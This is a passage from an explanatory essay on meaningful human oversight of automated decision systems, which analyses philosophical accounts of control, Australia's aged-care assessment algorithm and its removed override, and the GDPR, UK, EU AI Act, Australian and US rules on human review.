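The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted a person to remain accountable for what a weapon did. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) turned it into two conditions that any autonomous system must meet. The paper starts from guidance control, an idea in the philosophy of free will. On this view, people control an action if it comes from their own way of making decisions and that way responds to reasons. Someone who drives home out of habit still controls the car if they would brake for a child in the road.

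The tracking condition requires that the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The invented benefits agency's software would fail this condition if its managers thought that nobody should lose money while in hospital but the software had no information about who was in hospital.

The tracing condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A manager who approves software without understanding it doesn't satisfy the condition, and neither does a programmer who understands the code but doesn't know that the agency uses it to cut payments.

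Neither condition requires anyone to approve or even watch individual decisions.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, begin with the overseer instead of the system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person does this effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

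- *Causal power:* the person can make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access:* the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- *Self-control:* the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone too bored or exhausted to pay attention lacks this.
- *Fitting intentions:* the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

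Pseudo-options, as Sterz and colleagues call them, only seem to let a person influence the system, so they do not give an overseer causal power. Examples include pressing a broken stop button and taking actions that the workplace routinely ignores. A working button that would halt an entire production line is still a real option, even if it is an unattractive one.

Knowing which condition is missing helps in choosing a remedy. The doctors at the insurer Cigna, who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, lacked epistemic access and needed more time. An officer with a quota of debts to recover needs a different incentive. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses the four conditions to design overseers' jobs, and recommends stimulating tasks, autonomy and a chance to master the work. It notes that good job design may not be enough when an overseer has a conflicting interest.

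Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility by the first three conditions, so they summarize effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

The account is less helpful for predicting whether oversight will work. Sterz and colleagues say that effectiveness is a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. If a well-informed reviewer keeps missing errors, one can always conclude afterwards that the reviewer did not know enough. An institution would still have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

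### Where the accounts disagree

The two accounts can give different verdicts on the same arrangement:

| Arrangement | Tracking and tracing | The four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A furnace controller runs overnight within limits set by an engineer who understands it. Nobody is watching. | Both met | Not met, because there is no overseer |
| Software wrongly averages a claimant's annual income. A capable officer has the payslips, the time and the authority to correct every result. | Tracking fails for the software alone, but software and officer together can meet it | Met |
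| An officer understands a faulty system and could stop it, but cares only about recovering money. | Tracing is met; tracking depends on whose reasons count | Not met, because the officer's intentions don't fit the role |

The tracking and tracing verdict on the furnace seems more useful, because a night watchman would add little to a well-bounded machine. The second case depends on what counts as part of the system. An agency could claim to meet the tracking condition by including its officers, but the claim would hold only while they had time to make corrections.

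The third case shows a gap in the tracking condition. If the managers who deploy the software also want only to recover money, the software responds perfectly to the managers' reasons even when it takes money from people who owe nothing. The word "moral" presumably excludes such reasons, but then somebody has to decide which reasons are moral and relevant. Sterz and colleagues face a similar difficulty in deciding which intentions fit the role.

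### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if they had responsibility only on paper and little real control. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

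One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. Operators thought the valve was closed because an indicator light on the control panel had gone out, but this showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. The operators then cut back the emergency cooling. Many people blamed them, although a presidential commission also found serious faults in their training and in the control room's design.

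Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, this is unjust because a person who lacked the power or knowledge to prevent a failure was not morally responsible for it, whatever their job title. But in real cases, responsibility is often shared. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, had been looking at a phone and could probably have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's own software was driving, and had few safeguards against operators losing attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, so only Vasquez was held criminally responsible. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

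Overseers may notice when they have no real control. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. If people react the same way at work, nominal oversight could make them care less about results that others will still hold them responsible for.

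Manheim and Homewood's *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) proposes separating two things that are often both called "oversight". "Control" means acting before or during an operation to prevent a failure. "Oversight" means setting policy, or examining results afterwards to detect failures, repair them and discourage new ones. An officer who can stop a wrongful cut has control, while an auditor who finds it a year later has oversight. Sterz and colleagues call both oversight. The distinction is useful because oversight after the event can prevent the next failure only if somebody with control acts on the findings.

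### An assessment nobody could overrule

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) is a digital questionnaire linked to an algorithm that determines how much government-funded home care an older person can receive. A royal commission recommended a single assessment process in 2021, partly to replace separate systems for lower and higher needs. The IAT has set funding levels for a new programme, Support at Home, since 1 November 2025.

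A trained assessor interviews the older person and fills in the form. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* (2026), an account of a Senate hearing, this can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs, though assessors do about 24% of assessments by phone. The assessor also uses whichever of 11 standard clinical tests the case requires. The algorithm then takes account of what the person can do, how well their needs are already being met, and what complicates their situation. A second algorithm sets their priority in the queue. Finally, a delegate, the official who legally makes the decision, signs off on the result.

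A person gathers the data and officials decide when to update the algorithm, so the loop isn't fully closed. But the algorithm produces its result automatically, and neither the assessor nor the delegate can replace it. An official told the Senate hearing that the delegate provides "a point of check and balance" by confirming that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if they were the decision-maker but could not change the information they received.

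Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the assessor is in almost the opposite position to the Cigna doctors. The assessor may have spent hours with the person and presumably wants to get the result right, but has no causal power over the funding level once the answers are entered. The override function had become close to a pseudo-option. Internal papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing show that the software still had the function and prompted assessors for a reason when they used it. Guidance issued on 31 October 2025 limited its use to short-term programmes and residential care. For ongoing home support, the algorithm's result "must be accepted by the assessor".

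The department also planned to monitor overrides and raise any breaches of the guidance with assessors' employers, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach". Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must justify an override may avoid making one even when they should.

The tool's record on tracking is mixed. It treats people with the same answers alike, as the government wanted. But the algorithm can't respond to something important about a person if it fits none of the questions. Assessors can type notes to help them write a support plan, but the notes don't affect the funding level. Palliative Care Australia told Aged Care Insite that the IAT doesn't specifically assess palliative care needs (*Senate backs call to scrap aged care assessment tool*, 2026).

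The people behind the tool also disagree about its purpose. HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, reports that Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, considers the final system a betrayal of the group's intentions. The tracking condition mentions both designers and deployers but includes no rule for when their reasons conflict.

Tracing is difficult too. When asked who had removed the override, an official, Greg Pugh, told the Senate that the decision was "made by government". Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the result as agency laundering, in which people distance themselves from a decision by attributing it to an algorithm. This is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because responsibility is spread so widely that it is hard to locate. But the assessors could still end up in a crumple zone. Pugh also told the hearing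 that the IAT "is only as strong as the information entered into it", which is true of any calculation, but people could use it to blame a bad result on whoever filled in the form. So far, public criticism has mostly been directed at the minister and the department.

### How the override disappeared

Assessors could override the algorithm during an early trial in 2022, in which actors played older people. A live trial in 2023 produced 22,002 assessments, and the consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data. In its review, which is among the department's released papers, Taylor Fry said it was prudent to run such a system for a period before it directly determined funding. It listed as an important limitation of its opinion the possibility that a person would still make the final funding decision. It did not assess whether the algorithm was good enough to remove that person, which was outside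 the review's scope. In its talking points, the department later cited the same 22,000 assessments to answer how anyone could know the algorithm would be right without an override.

HelloCare reports that assessors had expected to be able to apply their clinical judgement to the algorithm's results. Officials told the Senate hearing that the decision to remove this ability was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* (2025) reports that providers and assessors said they learned of the decision only a few days before 1 November 2025.

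People even disputed whether a ban existed. In March 2026 the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said that talk of a removed override rested on a "misunderstanding" (HelloCare, 2026). That month Scarr (2026) pointed out in *Senate Speech* that the rule cited in the department's guidance doesn't mention overriding. The department's view is that the rule sets the criteria for each funding level, so assessors can't choose a different one. On this reading, no one had to prohibit overrides because the law never gave assessors the power to make them.

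### Reviews and repairs

An older person who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days to ask the department to review it. By the time of the Senate hearing, the department had received about 800 requests since November and finished 181 reviews, 24 of which led to a different decision. By early June 2026, according to Aged Care Guide, there had been 989 requests, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. Reviewers had confirmed 92 decisions and changed or cancelled 132. People had withdrawn 215 requests, and another 102 requests had no legal standing.

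Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the decisions they judged, which suggests that some assessments were going badly wrong. That percentage is a poor guide to how many, because the people who asked for a review probably had unusually strong cases, and there were only 989 requests, compared with the roughly 250,000 assessments that Rae said assessors completed in the first half of 2026. As in Michigan, the absence of an appeal is weak evidence that a decision was right. The reviewers presumably also had to apply the same funding criteria, so they could correct a mistaken answer but not a criterion that was wrong for everyone.

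In early June, Rae said he was not satisfied with how the tool set priorities and ordered a review of that part within three months, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026).

The department then made a smaller change. According to training materials described in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* (2026), from 29 June delegates could return a completed form to the assessor for correction. Previously, the software locked each form once the assessor finished it. The algorithm runs again on the corrected answers, and the delegate can see both results. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called this a workaround and "not really a fix".

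The change lets people affect the result, but only by changing the answers. This works when an assessor has ticked the wrong box. If every answer is accurate and the result is still unsuitable, the assessor must either accept it or change a true answer to get a better result. The department says it will monitor the algorithm's results and refine it, but exaggerated answers would damage its data by making people look less able than they are, and would hide the fault that led assessors to exaggerate. An override with a written reason would leave the answers intact and record the disagreement. Without such a record, officials could not tell the Senate hearing how often delegates had challenged a result.

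### The bill and the Ombudsman's report

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) explains that assessors could have overturned a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. The opposition Coalition, the Greens and Pocock sponsored the bill, and only the governing Labor party voted against it. The House of Representatives later rejected it. In August the Senate passed a motion calling for the tool to be abolished, which doesn't bind the government.

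Rae promised a narrower remedy on the morning the bill passed. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that delegates would be able to refer difficult cases to the System Governor, the head of the department, who could then use discretion. Rae expected this to apply to a "small number of people".

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not followed two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, on making automated decisions transparent and on auditing them.

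The Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are defensible, because the method is fairly simple but the published rules omitted the equations for its third part, the complicating factors. The department released more information on 6 October, though the Ombudsman said it wasn't yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

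The main recommendation was a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this and pointed to its planned route for complex cases. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the Ombudsman has oversight but no control. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) describes an interim report in which a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation to restore the override. By early December 2026, assessors still could not change a funding level.

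### Whether the government's reasons answer the objection

The government's best argument is consistency. Pugh told the Senate that under the old system, people with similar needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors approved 20% to 25% of home care packages at the highest level in 2024–25, but in some jurisdictions they approved as many as 60% at that level. This resembles the gap between asylum judges in Miami. However, the Miami judges worked in one court, and some of the Australian variation may reflect real differences in need.

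A fixed algorithm removes differences in how assessors turn answers into funding, but not in how they ask the questions or score the replies. It also doesn't help someone whose needs the form doesn't cover. If 100 people give identical answers but three of them have a serious problem that no question mentions, all 100 get the same funding even though their needs differ. Consistency is therefore a good reason to start from the algorithm's result and make assessors explain any departure, but a weak reason to forbid every departure.

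The government could make a stronger case from research on bail, where most judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have. That finding depended on records of what defendants did after release. Nobody has comparable evidence for the IAT. The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* (2026) reports that no independent clinicians had checked the algorithm's results against their own assessments. The Ombudsman didn't test its accuracy either.

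Critics also lack good figures. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that errors in the 11 clinical tests compound when the tool combines the results. If each test independently had a 5% chance of error and an assessor used all 11, the chance of at least one error would be 43%. But most people don't need all 11, some errors cancel out, and a small error may not change the funding level.

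Cost is harder to dismiss, because extra funding for one person may leave less for the next. Rae said in June that the algorithm was not a way to save money, but he later claimed that the override bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and lengthen waits by about five months. Egan calls these claims unsubstantiated. If they were right, assessors would be raising many people's funding. That could mean assessors are too generous or the algorithm is too strict, and we can't tell which from the cost alone.

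The government also points to A$4 billion in unspent funds under the old system. Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* summarises the government's position as a belief that assessors approve more support than people need. Some people may have left money unspent for other reasons, such as being unable to find a care worker or saving for a time when their health got worse.

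The bill did have a weakness on cost, since it allowed overrides only when the tool had underestimated someone's needs. But a government worried about spending could allow changes in both directions and cap the share of cases that each organisation may raise without further approval. It could also compare assessors' override rates and investigate the outliers. The longer wait is probably the same argument in another form, because recording an override takes a few minutes at the end of an assessment that may have lasted hours. (Waiting was already a problem. ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, from the national audit office, reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025.)

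The government's reasons justify using an algorithm and limiting discretion, but not denying assessors any way to change a result they can see is wrong. The government has partly conceded this by promising an escalation route.

### What the January route would need

The government expects the escalation route to begin in January 2027. It would restore causal power to the process, but two steps away from the person who met the claimant. The assessor would have to persuade the delegate, who would then have to persuade the System Governor. Whoever decides will have only the file, so the typed notes that the algorithm ignores could become the most important evidence. The head of the department also answers for its spending, which could create what Sterz and colleagues call a role conflict.

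The number of cases also matters. If delegates escalated just 1% of 250,000 assessments in six months, the System Governor would receive 2,500 cases, or about 20 every working day. One person could not study them all properly, so staff would have to review most of them. Whether their review was meaningful would depend on how much time they had and whether they felt free to disagree with the algorithm.

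The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, with a report due in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could begin to settle the argument by asking clinicians to assess a random sample of older people without seeing the algorithm's results. Some clinicians would disagree with each other, so at least two should assess each person. If the clinicians usually agreed with each other but differed from the algorithm, that would be strong evidence that assessors need the power to overrule it.

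## What the law counts as human involvement

An Australian aged-care assessor can spend three hours with an older person and have no power over the funding that an algorithm sets. It matters whether the law counts such an assessor as taking part in the decision, because in the EU and the UK people have special rights to human review of an important decision only if nobody was really involved in making it. Other laws impose duties based on the kind of decision, whether or not a person takes part.

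### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have a legal effect, such as ending a benefit, or that affect them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards.

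The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a loophole, because an organisation could have a clerk sign whatever the software decides. European data-protection authorities said in guidelines they adopted in 2018 that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the company gave only an outline and treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

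The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges worried that counting only the refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one since it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so people are protected even if they never object.

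After the SCHUFA judgment, the question is how far the score determines the result, and a human signature does little to show that. But the judgment doesn't define how much reliance is too much. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, its loan officers may never look beyond the score, or they may study each application and usually agree with the score. The refusal rate doesn't show which. SCHUFA said in response to the judgment that most of its clients considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own. Nobody could confirm this without the clients' records.

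In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the cases in which organisations may take solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three grounds would stay, but automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. At present an applicant can argue that a lender doesn't need to automate its refusals because it could employ loan officers, and the amendment would end that argument. The package's amendments to the AI Act became law in July 2026, but those to the GDPR had not been adopted by then.

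### Permission with safeguards in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. Organisations no longer need an exception to automate a significant decision, but they must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

A British lender can therefore let software refuse applicants without showing that automation is necessary or asking for consent, but an applicant can still ask for a person to review the decision. Two restrictions remain, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, generally need explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Organisations also can't justify an automated decision by relying on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that the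 law approves in advance.

The safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone or predict their behaviour. That brings the British test closer to the SCHUFA judgment, since heavy reliance on a score counts against a finding of meaningful involvement. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that define when involvement is or isn't meaningful. They could specify that token reviews don't count, or that a quick signature is enough.

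The police and other law-enforcement bodies work under parallel rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which use the same test but cover only decisions with adverse effects. A force may withhold the safeguards where necessary, for example to protect an investigation, as long as it reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. The person affected may never learn of the decision, so they depend on how well the force reconsiders it.

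### The British regulator's draft test

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance on these rules on 31 March 2026. According to Inside Privacy, its criteria require a reviewer to play an active part and be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing or building the system doesn't count as human involvement, because that work comes before any real decision and can't influence a particular outcome.

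On this reading, people who are only over the loop, setting its goals and limits, are not involved in its decisions. A well-designed system that nobody watches would count as under meaningful human control on the philosophers' account, but as solely automated under the ICO's draft. The two positions are compatible because a system can be under good control overall while the people it affects still need a way to challenge individual results.

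The draft's examples show that its scope depends heavily on the meaning of "decision". A machine that accepts or declines payment cards by type only applies a rule that a person has already set, so the guidance doesn't cover it. Freezing a bank account may be significant for some customers and trivial for others, so the draft encourages organisations that can't reliably tell these cases apart to give everyone the safeguards.

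The card example needs careful limits, because Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS also applied rules that people had set. The best distinction is probably that a card's type reveals little about its owner, whereas those systems analysed a person's records to reach a conclusion about them. The draft's broad definition of a decision, which covers outcomes reached after analysis, supports this reading. A final version could make the distinction explicit with a benefits example.

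The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the guidance was still a draft in June. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says it will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software. Many described their tools as decision support, but the ICO found that there was often no meaningful human involvement. By contrast, in government research cited in the ICO's draft impact assessment, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight.

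### Article 14 of the AI Act, duty by duty

The EU's AI Act approaches oversight from the other direction. It lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, including systems for hiring, scoring credit and assessing entitlement to public benefits, and requires human oversight of them. Under Article 14, the provider (usually the company that develops the system) must design it so that the people overseeing it can do five things:

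1. *Understand it.* Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to notice when it malfunctions. A benefits officer might need to know that a risk score is less reliable for people with irregular incomes.
2. *Stay alert to automation bias.* This duty matters most for systems that make recommendations. It is also the hardest to fulfil by instruction alone, since the biased AI's advice still influenced the recruiters and bankers whom Gaudeul and colleagues had warned about it.
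3. *Interpret the output correctly.* A fraud score of 80 could mean an 80% chance of fraud, or only that the claimant ranks above 80% of others. If fraud is rare, most people with the second kind of score are honest.
4. *Override it.* In any particular situation, overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its result.
5. *Stop it.* Overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. In a benefits office, that would mean stopping the cuts while the payments continue.

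The organisation using the system must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

These duties are close to the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out. But Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to do these things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that overseers must catch. An office could give its staff an override button, good training and 30 seconds per claim, and a regulator would have to argue over whether 30 seconds amounted to "necessary support".

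Under Article 15, if a high-risk system continues to learn in use, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. The Act calls these feedback loops. A reviewer who checks one case at a time can't see them, and few laws address them directly.

None of this applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to problems producing technical standards. For high-risk AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the start date is August 2028.

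A system on the market by 2 December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender could therefore buy a credit model in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying. Monthly retraining might not change that, because the Act doesn't treat changes as substantial if the provider planned them in the system's first conformity assessment. However, a model from before the deadline may never have had such an assessment.

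### Two Australian bills

Australia has no general equivalent of Article 22. By 2024, 46 provisions in federal Acts allowed computers to make decisions under those Acts, often with few safeguards, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney. Two bills introduced in 2026 would change the law in different directions.

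The first law concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Parliament passed the law on 19 August 2026 and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). It allows the agency's chief executive to have computer programs make "evaluative determinations". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim meets the rules.

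The program follows a decision tree instead of weighing up each case as a person would. The chief executive must first publish this tree as an instrument. The answer is always yes if circumstances A, B, C or D exist, and always no if E, F, G or H exist. A case that fits none of them goes to a human decision-maker. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a computer to establish, such as whether an item costs less than a set amount and is on an approved list.

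The government's main argument for automation is that people couldn't handle all of the more than 660,000 claims the agency processes each day. The Act immediately allows automation of payment claims and of how supports are grouped in some plans. The minister can later add other parts of the scheme through an instrument that Parliament can reject.

Brennan and colleagues say that, as far as they know, the power to automate discretion is unprecedented in Australian law. They argue that discretion exists for circumstances a fixed rule doesn't anticipate, and that the law should generally leave it to people unless automation clearly benefits the person affected. The department replies that truly discretionary cases will still go to a human. That depends on how well the instrument's drafters foresee which cases are unusual, because anyone who fits circumstance E is refused, whatever else is true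 of them.

The requirement for objective circumstances also gives less protection than it seems to. A computer could establish a person's average annual income, but Robodebt showed the danger of using that figure to answer a different question. Other safeguards address this danger more directly. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what a person could lawfully do. The department's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes an amendment that requires details of certain automated arrangements to appear online at least seven days before they start. A lawyer could spot a bad rule in a week but would have little chance of getting it changed in that time.

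The override is the weakest part. Only the chief executive can use the new power to replace a program's result with a better one, and may not delegate it. If one claim in a thousand went wrong, 660 would go wrong each day. Brennan and colleagues warn of a bottleneck in which people have to plead with the chief executive and cannot compel an answer. Santow and Sacher, writing for UTS (2026), add that similar powers in immigration are used only in highly exceptional circumstances.

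The memorandum partly answers this criticism. People keep the same right of review they would have had if a person had made the decision, and the chief executive can conduct the review personally, which the original bill had left unclear. The annual report must describe the kinds of results that the chief executive replaced or considered wrong. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists later Senate amendments, none of which gave staff the power to substitute results. An independent review of the changes is due in 2029.

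Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced the second bill, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, on 7 September 2026. It would set one standard for the whole federal government. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill's main elements as openness about where agencies automate decisions, mandatory human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review. In her speech, reported in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, she said that the government had accepted the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations for a legal framework and a monitoring body but had not carried them out.

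By late November the bill had not advanced beyond that first day, according to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), from the parliamentary tracker OPAX. Bills from outside the government seldom pass the House of Representatives. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has asked the Attorney-General to develop its own framework for federal agencies.

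### Rules for American federal agencies

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22 either. The main rules for its agencies are in M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to government services. An agency may have to treat a system as high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

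Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and train their operators. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and were supposed to stop using any system that didn't meet the requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver. The memorandum replaced a stricter one from 2024, which had also required agencies to notify people harmed by AI-assisted decisions and, in many cases, to let them opt out and deal with a person instead.

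The memorandum is executive branch policy for agencies, so a new administration can rewrite it without Congress. People harmed by a decision would generally have to rely on other law, as the Michigan claimants did when they argued that the state had denied them due process.

### Why a token reviewer is tempting

Under the European and British rules, an organisation can avoid the safeguards by involving a person. Suppose the invented benefits agency makes 10,000 significant decisions a day. If it automates them openly, 3% of claimants ask for a person to intervene, and each intervention takes an hour, it needs 40 officers working seven and a half hours a day. If officers properly review every decision for 15 minutes, it needs 333 officers. If they glance at each one for five seconds, it needs two.

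The two officers are by far the cheapest choice if nobody questions them, but the worst for claimants, who lose the right to human intervention they would have had under full automation and gain almost nothing in return.

Laws reduce this temptation either by refusing to count a token reviewer or by keeping the duties in place whoever reviews the decision:

| Rules | What brings a decision within them | Effect of adding a reviewer |
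|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | A genuine reviewer takes the decision outside the rules. A token one should not, and heavy reliance on a score can itself count as a decision. |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A genuine reviewer takes the decision outside the rules. A token one should not. |
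| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A use on the high-risk list | The duties remain. |
| Australia's new disclosure duty | A program that makes a significant decision or contributes substantially and directly to it | The duty remains. |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI output that is a principal basis for a significant decision | The duties can remain. |

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act will have to disclose certain automated decisions, but only by describing them in their privacy policies. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* explains what triggers this duty. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, notes that under the regulator's guidance, organisations can't avoid it by having a person review the output.

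Even if the law keeps these duties in place when a human is involved, organizations can try to avoid them by arguing that the AI played a minor role. An American agency can claim that the AI's output was one consideration among many, not a principal basis for the decision. A European provider can claim that its system does only preparatory work, which may exempt it from the high-risk rules. The AI Act limits this exemption by always treating a system on the high-risk list as high-risk if it profiles people.

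Brennan and colleagues describe a planned Australian tool for assessing the needs of people with disabilities. Staff would no longer be able to change the plan it generated and could only request a new assessment with different inputs. A spokesperson for the disability agency said the tool was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would conduct the assessments. Brennan and colleagues reply that involving a person makes a system less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome.

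### Enforcement so far

The clearest ruling on token human review came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers whom its software suspected of fraud, and it argued that its employees had made the decisions. The court found that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. A lower court later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to give two drivers the information they were entitled to.

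Data-protection authorities have mostly punished missing safeguards and poor explanations. Italy's authority fined the food-delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021 and €5 million in 2024, partly because riders had no adequate way to obtain human intervention or contest automated decisions. Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 after its software refused credit-card applications and the company didn't properly explain the refusals to applicants who asked why.

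The record elsewhere is more limited. The ICO drew its recruitment findings from voluntary talks with employers, research on public attitudes and earlier audits. Regulators can't enforce Article 14 against stand-alone systems until December 2027. iTnews reports that Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they did so.

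A token review is hard for an outsider to prove. A refusal letter with an officer's name on it looks the same whether the officer spent five seconds on the case or an hour, and a claimant who believes a person made the decision has no reason to invoke rights that apply only to automated decisions. The Uber drivers succeeded after years in court, with the support of a union and a campaign group. Regulators could check more easily by requiring organisations to record how long each review took, what the reviewer looked at and whether the result changed.

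## Where in the loop to place people

Regulators who know how long each review took can spot a token reviewer, but they still have to ask whether the reviewer was placed at the right point in the process. An officer who spends an hour on every proposed benefit cut will never see the claims the software passed over, and an auditor who reads last year's results can't stop this morning's cuts. Few organisations can afford to put capable people at every point, so they have to choose where to put them.

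### Oversight as a loop around the loop

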